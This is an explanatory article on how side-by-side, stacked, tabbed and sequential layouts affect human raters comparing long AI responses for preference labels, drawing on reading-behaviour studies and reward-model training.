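# Side-by-side versus one-at-a-time display of long AI responses in comparison interfaces

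## What layouts are used to compare two long responses?

In a comparison interface, a person, called the rater, reads two AI responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Developers use these verdicts, called preference labels, to train models and to rank finished chat systems. On the public site Arena, for instance, a visitor types a prompt, receives responses from two anonymous models, votes for one, and only then learns which models wrote them. Arena compiles its leaderboards from these votes, according to the site's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

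Two long responses do not fit on one screen, so the interface designer must decide which part raters see first and how they reach the rest. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training models from human feedback, Lambert calls the interface "more of an art than a science" and notes that the effect of small interface changes on people's behaviour is not well studied.

### From a comparison to a reward model

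In training, preference labels usually do their work through a reward model. This is a language model with a modified final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward. A higher number is supposed to mean a response that people would prefer. The rater never supplies that number, only a verdict on a pair, and the reward model has to work back from many verdicts to scores. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that one item beats another:

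P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

A and B are the two responses, and P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers A. The reward model gives A and B the scores r_A and r_B for the prompt. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*.

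Each preference label produces a penalty equal to −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model strictly needs only to put responses in the right order, and that an ordinary classifier can learn this too. Both methods train on the same pairwise judgments. Interfaces often collect more detail, such as a rating on a five- or eight-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce it to a binary signal before training, as Lambert describes.

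The formula has a term for each response but none for how the responses are displayed. If a rater picks A because they never scrolled down to the better half of B, the label is identical to one from a rater who read both in full, and training raises r_A either way. Position bias, a preference caused by a response's place or order rather than its content, enters the data in the same way.

### The layouts

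A side-by-side display shows both responses on screen at once, in left and right panels. In the simplest version, each panel is as long as its text and the whole page has one scroll bar, so the two texts move together as the rater scrolls. Line 60 on the left always sits next to line 60 on the right, even if the two lines cover different points.

Raters can read either response first, though the left panel is an obvious place to start for someone who reads from left to right. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters moved between a prompt and two responses, and found that they sometimes went from one response to the other and back before deciding.

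A narrow window can turn a side-by-side layout into a stacked one. The *Side-by-Side LLM Output Comparison* template in the annotation tool Label Studio sets each of its two boxes to 49% of the available width and lets the second drop below the first when the window is too narrow for both. Raters with small windows would then see a different layout from their colleagues, and no one could tell this from the preference labels alone.

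The side-by-side display with in-panel scrolling puts each response in a box of fixed height that scrolls independently. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used such boxes to record how people read chatbot answers, with the questions for the rater underneath. Both openings are in view at the start, but the rater has to move the pointer into each box and scroll to see the rest. The rater sets the reading order and can line up any passage of one response with any passage of the other, which a shared scroll does not allow. A likely but avoidable drawback is that the voting buttons can be in view from the beginning, so a rater can reach them without scrolling through the hidden text.

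A stacked display puts both responses on one page, one above the other. With long responses, the rater sees only the beginning of the upper one and has to scroll past all of it to reach the lower one. The layout strongly suggests reading from top to bottom, although a rater can skip down and start with the second. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes an extension for the VSCode editor that stacks two suggested code completions. The extension randomises which model's completion goes on top and holds back the faster completion until the slower one is ready. Without that wait, the models' speed would have influenced the reading order, because users would often have read one completion before the other appeared.

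A tabbed display shows one response at a time, usually at full width, and lets the rater switch by tab, button or swipe. The layout determines which response is open first. The rater initially sees the beginning of that response and perhaps only a label for the other. To see everything, the rater has to scroll within each response and switch at least once. The rater can switch as often as they like but cannot see a sentence from each response at the same time.

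In a one-at-a-time display without return, the rater reads the first response, then the second permanently replaces it. The layout fixes the reading order. Raters can reread the response on screen, but when they give a verdict, they have only their memory or notes of the first one. If the designer lets raters go back, the display works much like a tabbed one.

In the two-stage layout, raters first judge each response alone and then compare all the responses together. The best-known example is the labelling interface for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shows in screenshots. The rater scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. The rater then ranked all the responses to the prompt from best to worst, with ties allowed.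 Each prompt had between four and nine responses, and a ranking of nine could supply up to 36 pairs for the reward model. The team dropped tied pairs.

When a form asks raters to score each response before comparing them, the layout controls what they see first, but by the comparison stage they have already read, or at least scored, every response and can revisit them in any order. This form is still in use. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators score each response on criteria such as factual grounding, safety and format before comparing the candidates side by side.

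### How much fits on a screen: an illustration

In an invented example, a screen shows 40 lines of text, with 14 words per line at full width and 7 at half width, and two responses are 900 words each. The example leaves out the prompt, margins and buttons. Each response takes up about 64 lines, or 1.6 screens, at full width and about 129 lines, or 3.2 screens, at half width.

A stacked page shows one response after the other, each 1.6 screens long. A side-by-side page shows the same responses in two columns, each 3.2 screens long. Both pages are therefore 3.2 screens long, and the first screen of each shows 560 words. On the stacked page, all of those words come from the first response, while on the side-by-side page, half come from each.

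| Layout | On the first screen | Scrolling needed to bring every line into view |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side, shared page scroll | 280 words of each response | 2.2 screens |
| Side-by-side, in-panel scrolling (boxes as tall as the screen) | 280 words of each response | 2.2 screens in each box, 4.4 in all |
| Stacked | 560 words of the first response, none of the second | 2.2 screens |
| Tabbed or one-at-a-time | 560 words of the first response, none of the second | 0.6 screens in each response, 1.2 in all, plus one switch |

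The last column counts only the scrolling needed to bring the text into view, and a reader may scroll more than that. Under a shared scroll, someone who finishes the left response before starting the right one scrolls down 2.2 screens, back up 2.2 and down another 2.2, or 6.6 in total. On the stacked page, the same reader needs to scroll only 2.2 screens.

The column also doesn't show a drawback specific to stacking. Matching passages in the two responses, such as their opening sentences or conclusions, are about 64 lines apart, but the screen holds only 40, so a rater can't see both at once. On this imaginary screen, that would be possible only if the upper response were shorter than about 560 words.

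Panels can also be narrower than half a screen. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a study of AI reasoning about hospital patients, showed raters four panes: the patient's context and timeline, a reference response, response A and response B. If four such panes were equal columns on the screen imagined here, each line would hold three or four words and a 900-word response would fill 6.4 screens.

### The display and the question

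How an interface displays responses is separate from the question the rater answers about them. Raters may be asked to rate each response, such as with a score from 1 to 7, or to choose between the two. Either question can be used whether the responses are shown together or one at a time. According to Potato's *Pairwise Comparison Annotation*, the annotation tool offers a side-by-side display in which the rater clicks on the better response or moves a slider to show how much better it is, and a designer can attach several such questions to one pair. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) combined a rating question with a two-response display. Three annotators scored 100 pieces of writing one by one, with each piece shown together with its rival in random order.

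The opposite combination, a choice between two responses with only one on display, is rarer, but Chang and colleagues have an example. In part of their study, users saw a single text box and said whether they preferred the current response or the previous one, which had answered their previous question. This condition differs from their side-by-side condition in more than the display, because the question put to the rater and the prompts behind the two responses also differ.

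Much of the literature ties the number of responses shown to the kind of judgment requested, sometimes by definition. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, defines absolute feedback as a score for a response evaluated individually. *Frankentext* (2025), which comes closer than most to the lengths considered here, had annotators evaluate 30 long stories singly and 20 pairs comparatively, with a separate interface for each task. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants scored single captions from 1 to 5 and, in other tasks, chose between two. Any difference between the tasks could come from the number of captions on screen or from the kind of answer.

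In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), thirteen crowd workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, while another thirteen compared the same responses in pairs, choosing one or calling them equal. The researchers treated the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one and compared these preferences with the direct choices. The two disagreed in 59.4% of 500 comparisons according to the paper's results table, or 58% according to its text.

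Outright reversals, where one method favoured A and the other B, make up only about 14% of the comparisons. In most of the rest, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Elsewhere in the paper, Bansal and colleagues give such cases half credit, and by that rule agreement between the two methods is roughly 63%. When all raters made direct choices, a single rater agreed with a panel of three at almost the same rate, 62.7%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first compares two panels, but a good part of the reported disagreement between methods may be ordinary disagreement between people.

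In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the display by keeping the 1-to-7 rating but showing raters both responses together. The verdicts from these ratings disagreed with those from the single-response ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. They do not report how often two rounds of single-response rating would have disagreed, so it is unclear how much of the 58% the display caused. The responses were also short, averaging just under 50 words.

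*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compares three settings, each differing from the previous one in a single way. In the first, professional translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, giving each error a category and a severity. In the second, they did the same with two translations side by side. In the third, they still saw two translations side by side, but said which was better instead of marking errors. The same three people judged each translation in all three settings.

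For English to German, agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.23 to 0.36 when annotators saw the second translation alongside the first. It fell back to 0.24 when the question changed. Comparing only the first and third settings would have shown almost no difference and hidden two sizeable effects that cancel out. The pattern was the same but much weaker for Chinese to English, at 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24. The passages averaged about 72 and 32 English words, so everything fitted on the screen and scrolling had little effect on the result.

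## How do raters read when both responses are on screen?

A preference label records a rater's judgment but not how the rater read the responses. Two research teams have recorded people as they read pairs of responses side by side. *Tracing How Annotators Think*, by Karin de Langis and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota, presents their dataset, PreferRead. Chang and colleagues built IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models) using two boxes, each with its own scrolling. Neither team showed the same pairs in a second layout, so their results can't show how much of the reading behaviour the side-by-side layout causes.

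### How the two teams recorded reading

De Langis's team took 1,000 pairs of responses from a public set of conversations with an AI assistant. They recruited 300 raters online, and each judged ten pairs, so every pair received three verdicts. The page showed the prompt and both responses, all blurred except for a small area around the cursor, and raters moved the cursor along the lines to read. The software randomly chose which response went on the left, and it logged when the cursor entered and exited each character.

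Cursor position here is a proxy for where the rater is looking. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025), which uses the same technique, notes that its reading times correlate strongly with those from eye tracking. Earlier experiments with the technique, though, had people read only a sentence or two. In a pilot of PreferRead, 7 of the 68 people who answered a survey complained that it slowed them down. If every line takes more effort to read, raters may give up sooner than they would with ordinary text.

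Chang's team left the text legible and used each rater's webcam to estimate where they were looking. About ten times a second, the site logged the positions of the gaze and the cursor, and the character at each position. Raters chose topics they wanted to learn about, asked at least three questions on each, and compared two chatbots' answers. Webcams track gaze less precisely than laboratory equipment like that used for OASST-ETC, an earlier eye-tracking dataset. Chang's team checked accuracy by having raters look at the centre of the screen, and accepted anyone who scored at least 70%. They also encouraged raters to move the mouse to wherever they were looking, so the cursor data are less representative of how people move the mouse unprompted.

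| | PreferRead | IFLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,000 pairs, three raters each | 695 pairs, one rater each |
| Record of reading | Cursor over blurred text | Webcam gaze and cursor over legible text |
| Prompts | From existing conversations | The rater's own questions |
| Response length | About 136 words on average, none above 338 | Short, medium and long groups, without word counts |
| Data removed | Trials with under 10% of words read (1.9% of trials) | 24 of 83 raters, with 9.4% of tasks |

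The responses in PreferRead are short partly because the team left out the longest tenth of the items. The imaginary screen in the earlier example held 280 words of each response side by side. The average PreferRead response would fit on it with room to spare, and the longest would run over by about eight lines.

There is no direct word count for the IFLLM responses. The closest figure comes from small language models that Chang's team trained to imitate the responses they had collected. Those models' answers averaged 229 words or tokens (the paper does not give the unit). The team's "long" responses needed scrolling, but many may have been well short of the 900 words in the example.

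### How much of each response raters read

*Tracing How Annotators Think* reports average coverage of 0.55 for responses and 0.59 for prompts. Coverage is the share of a text's words on which a rater's gaze or cursor rested for a minimum time, which was 160 milliseconds in this study. The team discarded any rest of more than four seconds, since the rater had probably stopped reading.

A coverage of 0.55 can't be converted into the share of a response that raters actually took in, because nobody has measured the coverage of a complete reading with the PreferRead interface. It would be well below 1, since even a careful reader spends almost no time on words such as "a" and "the", or on predictable ones such as the speaker labels in these conversations. *TURead* (2023), a dataset of eye movements in Turkish, shows that this is common even when people read aloud. Of the 964 target words that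 those readers passed over without looking at them directly, 790 were short.

De Langis's team found that raters rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. Readers' tendency to skip short words is unlikely to explain this trend, since short words are presumably about as common at the end of a response as at the start.

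On average, raters skipped 21.7 words in the rejected response and 15.6 in the chosen one, a difference of about six words, which is less than a typical sentence. These counts seem to use a stricter definition of skipping than the coverage figure, since a coverage of 0.55 leaves out 45% of the words, or about 61 in an average response. The paper does not define a skipped word separately, but possibly it is one the cursor never touched.

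The team interprets the pattern as raters stopping early, often having reached a verdict partway through the text. Skimming could explain some of it instead. A rater who moves the cursor quickly through the last paragraph can leave much the same gaps as one who never reaches it, but might still notice a warning or a block of code there. The cursor logs could distinguish the two cases, since they record the last word each rater reached.

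IFLLM provides clearer examples of stopping early. Chang's team grouped gaze paths by shape. One group of raters read steadily to the end, another read up to a certain point and then reread what they had already seen, and a third barely read the response. The paper does not give the size of each group.

Those sizes also wouldn't show how common stopping early is, because Chang's team had already removed some of the least attentive raters. The team flagged 39 of 83 raters for an average score below 0.75 for how much of their gaze fell inside the response boxes, or below 0.3 for how far into a response they looked. It then read raters' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 people whose summaries were weak or non-committal.

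The second cutoff is lenient, since a rater could pass it by getting less than a third of the way through the average response. Nearly half of the raters missed at least one cutoff, which suggests that inattention was common, though a badly positioned webcam can produce the same scores. Because the cutoffs apply to a rater's average, someone who usually read enough could remain in the data despite hardly reading a few comparisons.

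Raters seem more likely to miss the end of a longer response. In medium and long responses, their gaze concentrated on the early part, while in short ones a large share of it fell at the end. The scrolling boxes may partly explain this. The opening of a long response stays in view until the rater scrolls, so the gaze recorded there also includes any glances made while the rater is thinking or about to type.

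Chang and colleagues also report that raters progressed more slowly through longer responses, but this is weaker evidence because they rescaled every session to run from 0 to 1 before plotting how far into the response raters had got. On that scale, someone who reads everything at a constant speed would also seem to progress more slowly through a longer response. Suppose a rater reads 200 words a minute and then needs another minute to answer the questions and type the next prompt. If we leave aside the second response, the rater finishes a 100-word response after half a minute, a third of the way through the session, and a 400-word response after two minutes, two thirds of the way through.

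In PreferRead, raters neglected the ends of responses that would mostly fit on one screen, so stopping early does not depend on scrolling. More text and more scrolling would probably increase this neglect, as the results by length group in IFLLM suggest. Neither dataset is enough to estimate the rate of early stopping for 900-word responses.

### Going back to a response

De Langis's team counted a part of the page as re-read when a rater left it for another part and then came back, spending at least one second on each visit. Raters re-read part of the page in 54% of trials, and most did so in some but not all of their ten trials.

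Raters returned to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, to the prompt in 26.1%, and to the response they rejected in 25.4%. The paper's abstract describes returns to the prompt as rare, although they were slightly more common than returns to the rejected response. Among raters who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen response last.

De Langis and her colleagues suggest that this last visit is a final check before submitting the verdict. The visit may also be partly a by-product of the method, because raters use the cursor both to reveal the text and to vote. A rater who rests it on the favoured response while deciding would appear to be reading. The one-second minimum filters out quick crossings but not this kind of pause.

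Most raters did not move around much between the prompt and the two responses. The shortest route through all three takes two moves, and raters averaged 2.47. In 17.7% of trials, raters went back and forth between the two responses, which the paper calls a loop.

The raters' overall agreement was only fair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more, while those who disagreed made more loops, even though a loop is a form of re-reading. This is probably because a single return visit usually confirms a verdict, while a rater who crosses between the responses several times cannot decide. Raters who disagreed also took slightly longer routes (2.56 moves against 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315).

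Indecision can come from the pair as much as from the rater. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) found that people switched between two images more often per second when they were unsure of their choice. In *The Complexity of Comparative Judgments in Assessing Argumentative Writing* (2021), teachers compared student essays while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. The relationship between effort and the gap in quality between two essays depended on whether the teacher's verdict was accurate. Only 16 teachers provided usable data, but the results also suggest that signs of effort don't necessarily mean a rater is careless.

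De Langis and colleagues propose flagging raters who re-read repeatedly as possibly low in confidence. The flag could be useful, but a team that deleted the flagged labels might mostly delete pairs that are close in quality. Such pairs are also hard to identify from the text alone. Raters did not re-read pairs with similar meanings, as measured by a language model, more than other pairs.

Coverage, unlike re-reading, had no clear relation to agreement. It averaged 0.58 among raters who agreed and 0.57 among those who disagreed, and the paper concludes that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality. But agreement is a weak test of label quality, because if all three raters skip the last paragraph of a response, they may well agree on a verdict that ignores it.

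### Is the second response skimmed?

Chang and colleagues report that raters read the left response faster than the right. They base this on the same curves over rescaled session time, which mix speed with reading order. Halfway through a session, someone who reads left to right may have finished the left response and only just started the right. The left curve would then rise earlier even if the person read both at the same speed. So the result may not mean that raters read the second response more carefully than the first, even if most people start on the left.

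The team also found that raters looked at different parts of the text on each side. In medium-length responses on the right, they concentrated on the opening words. On the left, they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the lines below. The site assigned chatbots to the boxes at random, so differences in content probably don't explain this, and the team suggests that the layout changes where people look.

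Webcam error could account for part of this. The end of the first line on the left and the start of the first line on the right are both near the middle of the screen, so estimates biased towards the middle would overstate attention to both. That bias would not explain the attention to the start of the lower lines on the left.

Raters may well read the second response differently from the first, but they could read it either faster or more carefully. *The Effect of Relevance on Children's Multiple Text Reading*, an eye-tracking study of children comparing two texts, points out that readers of the first text cannot yet know which parts will matter for the comparison. They have a better idea when they read the second. A rater might use that knowledge to jump to the relevant passages, or might slow down to check each claim against the first response. A tired or impatient rater would be more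 likely to skim.

PreferRead does not yet answer the question because it sorts its reading results by chosen and rejected response, not by which one the rater read first. The released data should make that analysis possible, since the cursor log shows which response each rater opened first. Researchers could then compare coverage and the last word reached between first and second readings. Each pair had three raters and the sides were random, so the same response will often have been first for one rater and second for another. Comparing those readings would remove most of the influence of the response's content.

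Raters chose their own reading order, which makes its effect hard to isolate. For instance, a rater might start with the response that looks shorter and cover more of it because it is shorter. Screen position avoids this problem because the software assigned it at random. If raters covered less of a response when it appeared on the right, position must have contributed, and if they also strongly tended to start on the left, reading order would be the obvious explanation.

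The IFLLM data would support a similar analysis of legible text in scrolling boxes. Chang's team already calculated the furthest character that raters reached in each box, as an input to a model that predicts preferences. The paper does not report the averages for the left and right boxes, though comparing them would be the simplest test of whether raters get less far into one side.

### Do raters read more of what they prefer?

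In both datasets, raters gave more attention to the response they chose. They skipped fewer words of it in PreferRead and returned to it more often. In IFLLM, Chang's team used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to test how well reading behaviour predicts the verdict. With 50 features, most of them measures of gaze and cursor movement, it was right 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard reward models given only the text of the question and responses.

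That 64% is probably slightly too high, because the team selected the 50 features using all the comparisons, including those on which they later tested the forest. With the full set of features, which required no selection, the forest was right 61% of the time. Reading behaviour helps predict a person's verdict, but the predictions are often wrong.

One of the stronger results is that the forest was more likely to predict a preference for the right response when the rater had read further into it. The team found this by varying the furthest character the rater reached in that response, holding every other feature fixed, and averaging the forest's predictions over all the comparisons. The effect levelled off among raters who had read very little and among those who had read a great deal.

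The measure of how far a rater reads counts characters, so it can be high only for long responses. People often prefer longer responses, so some of the apparent effect of reading further may come from length. Varying one feature at a time does not fully separate the two effects, because it also creates impossible cases, such as a rater who reaches character 2,000 of a 600-character response.

Chang and colleagues explain the result by saying that people tend to finish responses they like. De Langis's team proposes that raters recognise a weak response early and stop reading. In both accounts, raters' preferences affect how much they read. But how much they read could also affect their preferences, because a rater who abandons a response halfway can give it credit only for the useful content in its first half.

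Experiments with images support the first direction, at least for the final moments of a decision. Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded the gaze of 30 people over 1,800 choices between AI-generated images. About a second before deciding, people shifted their gaze towards the image they went on to choose. They also looked at chosen images for longer and returned to them more often. Viewers can take in most of an image at a glance, so they are unlikely to have needed the extra viewing to finish seeing it. Raters may likewise return to the response they are about to choose just before deciding. But a shift in the final second cannot explain why a rater stopped reading the other response much earlier.

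More attention does not always mean approval. In one example from *Tracing How Annotators Think*, a user asks what to mix into beef patties, and a response claims in passing that people use mayonnaise as a weapon. The rater's cursor stayed on that phrase unusually long, presumably out of puzzlement, but the rater still chose that response.

Whether readers pay more attention to higher-scoring texts can depend on how researchers measure attention. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 38 students, who read pairs of texts averaging 65 words, one text after the other, then saw both together and rated them. The researchers compared the eye movements with quality scores for the same texts from an existing benchmark. Texts with higher scores received more gaze time per pixel and more backward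 eye movements, but less total fixation time. Together, the three measures explained about 10% of the variation in scores.

To find out whether reading further changes a verdict, researchers would have to control how far people read, for example by asking one group for a verdict partway through both responses and another group only after the end. Neither PreferRead nor IFLLM controlled this, so the link between reading and preferring remains a correlation.

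If raters form a view early and then finish only the response they favour, a serious error in its last paragraph can still change their minds, but they will miss a strong last paragraph in the other response. This would most disadvantage responses that work through a problem before giving the answer. A reward model trained on many such verdicts would learn to give more weight to a good opening than raters would have if they had read everything.

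## What changes when only one response is visible at a time?

A rater who can see both responses can check a claim in one against the other at a glance. When only one response is visible, the rater has to remember the claim or switch back to reread it. How often people switch back depends partly on how much they can remember and how long switching takes.

### Memory and the cost of another look

Plumlee and Ware (2006), in *Zooming Versus Multiple Window Interfaces*, modelled this trade-off for people who work with large maps. To compare two distant places on a map, a person can zoom out of one and into the other, or open a window on each and look back and forth. The model adds up the time this takes:

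T = S + V × (B + D)

T is the total time, S is the setup time, V is the number of visits to either place, B is the travel time per visit, and D is the time spent looking.

The number of visits depends on memory. Suppose each place contains n objects and a person can remember M of them at once. The person memorises M objects in the first place, travels to the second to check them, memorises the next M there, and travels back. Each trip checks M objects, so comparing two matching groups takes this many visits, with the fraction rounded up:

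V = 1 + ⌈n/M⌉

Someone who can remember three objects at a time needs three visits for six objects, while someone who can remember only one needs seven.

Plumlee and Ware initially set M at three, based on laboratory studies of memory for simple shapes. They estimated that an eye movement between windows takes at most 0.1 seconds and a zoom out and back in takes 5.2 seconds, with 0.8 seconds of looking per visit. Windows took longer to set up, at 22 seconds against 2, mainly because people had to create, resize and position them. For a task in which people searched six groups of objects for the one that matched a sample, these estimates gave:

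Zooming: T = 15.5 + 4.5n

Separate windows: T = 29.0 + 0.7n

The two lines cross at about 3.5 objects per group. With fewer objects, the windows take longer to set up than they save.

Twenty people then tried both interfaces on groups of coloured geometric shapes. Zooming was faster with one or two shapes per group, there was no clear difference with three or four, and windows were faster with five or seven. But people made far more errors when zooming, apparently because they went back too rarely. The model did not cover errors. With seven shapes per group, people visited the group they chose 1.7 times on average before declaring a match. According to the model, someone who could remember three shapes perfectly would need two visits, and someone who could remember only one would need four.

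In a second experiment, an eye tracker counted how often ten people looked between windows. They did so more often than would be necessary, according to the model, even for someone who could remember only one shape at a time. Plumlee and Ware concluded that people check one feature per glance and hardly rely on memory when looking back takes little effort, but try to remember more, give up sooner and make more mistakes when it takes a lot.

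They advise designers to consider extra windows when a comparison involves more than two or three features and the alternative takes more than a second or two. One alternative they mention is flipping between web pages, which is similar to switching tabs.

### Applying the model to two long responses

Two 900-word answers about getting a refund for a cancelled flight might both cover the deadline, the amount, whom to contact, the documents required, the exceptions and how to appeal, but disagree on several of these points. In the map experiment, people could reject a group as soon as they found one mismatch, but a rater comparing these answers carefully has to check all six points and weigh all the disagreements.

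| How the rater gets from one response to the other | Time per trip | Six trips, one claim at a time | Two trips, three claims at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance between panels | 0.1 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Tab switch, if each tab keeps its scroll position | 1.5 seconds | 9 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Scroll on a stacked page | 4 seconds | 24 seconds | 8 seconds |
| One-at-a-time display without return | One trip only | Impossible | Impossible |

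The time for a glance is Plumlee and Ware's estimate, but the times for switching tabs and scrolling are guesses. If the display doesn't let the rater return to the first response, the rater moves between the responses only once and has to remember all six claims.

A rater can compare two passages at a glance only if both are on screen. If the deadline is on line 10 of the left response and line 90 of the right one, a rater with a side-by-side display has to scroll too. But the panels are already in place, so this display avoids the setup time that made windows slower in the map experiment. When both passages are visible, the model predicts that side-by-side display is faster even for a single claim, though it does not account for the narrower lines.

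None of these trips takes long compared with the reading. At 200 words a minute, the two responses take nine minutes to read, and 24 seconds of scrolling adds less than 5%. The greater risk is that raters will guess instead of making another trip, as people did when zooming. But a zoom took about five seconds, and a tab switch might be quick enough to avoid this problem.

The experiments used visual patterns, so the figures of one and three objects do not apply to claims in a text. Plumlee and Ware point out that once people can name a pattern, they can store it in verbal memory as a single item, however complex. Their participants may have done this even with shapes. Silently repeating four animal names, which occupies verbal memory, had a small effect on how long people took when they zoomed but none when they used windows. A rater could similarly remember a whole paragraph as "apply within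 14 days".

However, raters will summarise only the points that seem important on first reading. Suppose the second response warns that accepting a voucher can cancel the right to a refund. The rater may not remember whether the first response also mentioned this. If they can't go back to check, they might give the second response credit for a warning that both contain.

### Does scrolling make a text harder to understand?

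A rater who wants to go back to a claim has to find it again, and scrolling may make this harder. In *To Scroll or Not To Scroll*, Sanchez and Wiley (2009) describe an earlier experiment by Piolat, Roussey and Thunin in which readers were better at relocating information when a text was divided into pages than when it scrolled. Sanchez and Wiley then tested whether scrolling also affects understanding.

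In the first experiment, 40 students had 15 minutes to read an illustrated text of about 2,700 words on the causes of ice ages. Half read it as one scrolling page and half as 13 separate pages, one for each section, with links to the next and previous page. The students then wrote an essay on what causes ice ages, without access to the text. Out of five key concepts, the paged group's essays contained an average of 2.5 and the scrolling group's 1.4.

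The students also took a test of working memory, in which they checked sums while remembering a series of letters. Students with lower scores tended to write weaker essays in the scrolling group, but memory scores had no clear relationship to essay quality in the paged group.

The second experiment used a 3,500-word text on the Irish potato famine and 37 new students. The paged group included an average of 3.6 out of eight concepts and the scrolling group 3.3, but the difference was not significant. Memory scores again predicted how well students did only in the scrolling group. The fitted lines suggest that students with very high memory scores did better with scrolling than with pages.

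Both experiments found that scrolling was worse for readers with less working memory, but only the first found that it was worse on average. Each group had about 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A university thesis, *The effect of text navigation and language proficiency on comprehension and memory* (2024), found no significant difference between scrolling and paging. This is compatible with the second experiment, where scrolling made little difference on average.

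Sanchez and Wiley suggest several reasons for the effect. Readers may use some of their memory to keep track of where things are in a scrolling text, or they may get lost. Page breaks may also prompt them to pause and connect what they have read. In both of their experiments, the breaks fell between sections. Piolat's team had divided their text into pages of equal length and found no significant improvement in readers' summaries, possibly because the breaks interrupted important passages. Splitting a response into pages at its headings would therefore probably work better than splitting it after a fixed number of lines.

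These results do not settle whether to show one response or two at a time, because long responses need scrolling in any of these layouts. If scrolling makes reading harder, tabs may have a slight advantage, because a response takes up fewer screens at full width. But the students read a single text to learn from it, and comparing two texts may place different demands on memory.

### Reading times for responses shown one after the other

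*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they judged pairs of responses shown one at a time. The researchers took 360 prompts from OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset of prompts and rated responses. For each prompt, they selected the two most contrasting responses that would fit on the screen.

Each participant received 45 prompts and judged 30 of them, skipping topics they did not know enough about. They read the prompt, read and rated the first response, did the same with the second, and then chose the one they preferred. The procedure had no step for returning to the first response.

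Readers spent more time per word on the responses that the dataset labels as rejected than on the preferred ones. They also made more fixations (pauses of the gaze) per word, and their first fixation on a word lasted longer. All three effects were small (d = 0.20, 0.17 and 0.18, where d is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences). If the differences follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.20 means that readers spent more time per word on the rejected response in about 58% of pairs.

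Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also analysed 107 pairs separately, apparently those judged by all three assigned readers. The effects were slightly larger, with d values between 0.20 and 0.26. Averaging over three readers probably removed some noise.

In the side-by-side studies, by contrast, raters gave more attention to the response they chose. Layout may not explain this difference, because the studies also differ in several other ways.

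The preferred and rejected labels in this analysis come from the original dataset. The 24 people whose eyes the team tracked made their own choices, but the analysis did not use them. If a participant liked a response that the dataset labels as rejected, the time they spent on it still counted as time on a rejected response. The result therefore describes how people read responses that others rated lower, not how they read responses they are about to reject themselves.

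Some of the difference probably comes from the wording of the responses. The team also used a language model to predict reading times from the text of each response, without any preference data or the other response in the pair. The model predicted longer times per word (d = 0.12) and longer first fixations (d = 0.22) for the rejected responses, though neither difference was significant in the smaller set of 107 pairs. The rejected responses may have contained more confusing phrases. Word length does not explain the difference, because the preferred responses had longer words on average.

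The preferred responses contained significantly more words, so a reader could spend more time per word on a rejected response and still spend less time on it overall. Suppose a reader spends 0.25 seconds per word on a preferred response of 70 words, and 10% longer per word on a rejected response of 50 words. The reader then spends 17.5 seconds on the preferred response and about 13.8 seconds on the rejected one.

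The average time per word, 0.53 seconds, seems to leave out the words that people skipped. People made only 0.78 fixations per word, and the first fixation on a word lasted about a third of a second. These figures are consistent if the average covers only the words that people looked at, about half of the total. If so, a reader who skips most of a response but studies the rest would have a high time per word.

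Raters in the earlier PreferRead study covered 55% of the words in a response. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found a similarly high rate of skipping with responses that averaged 58 words and fitted on one screen, so 55% coverage doesn't necessarily mean that people gave up partway through. Because the responses were so short, their study could hardly have detected the skipping near the end that PreferRead found in rejected responses.

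The layout may still have contributed. In the side-by-side studies, part of the extra attention to the chosen response came from return visits, which this procedure did not provide for. That could explain why the chosen response drew less extra attention here, but not why participants spent more time per word on the rejected one. Researchers would need to show the same pairs in both layouts to measure the layout's effect. A simpler first step would be to sort the public OASST-ETC recordings by each participant's own choice.

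### Remembering a response that is no longer visible

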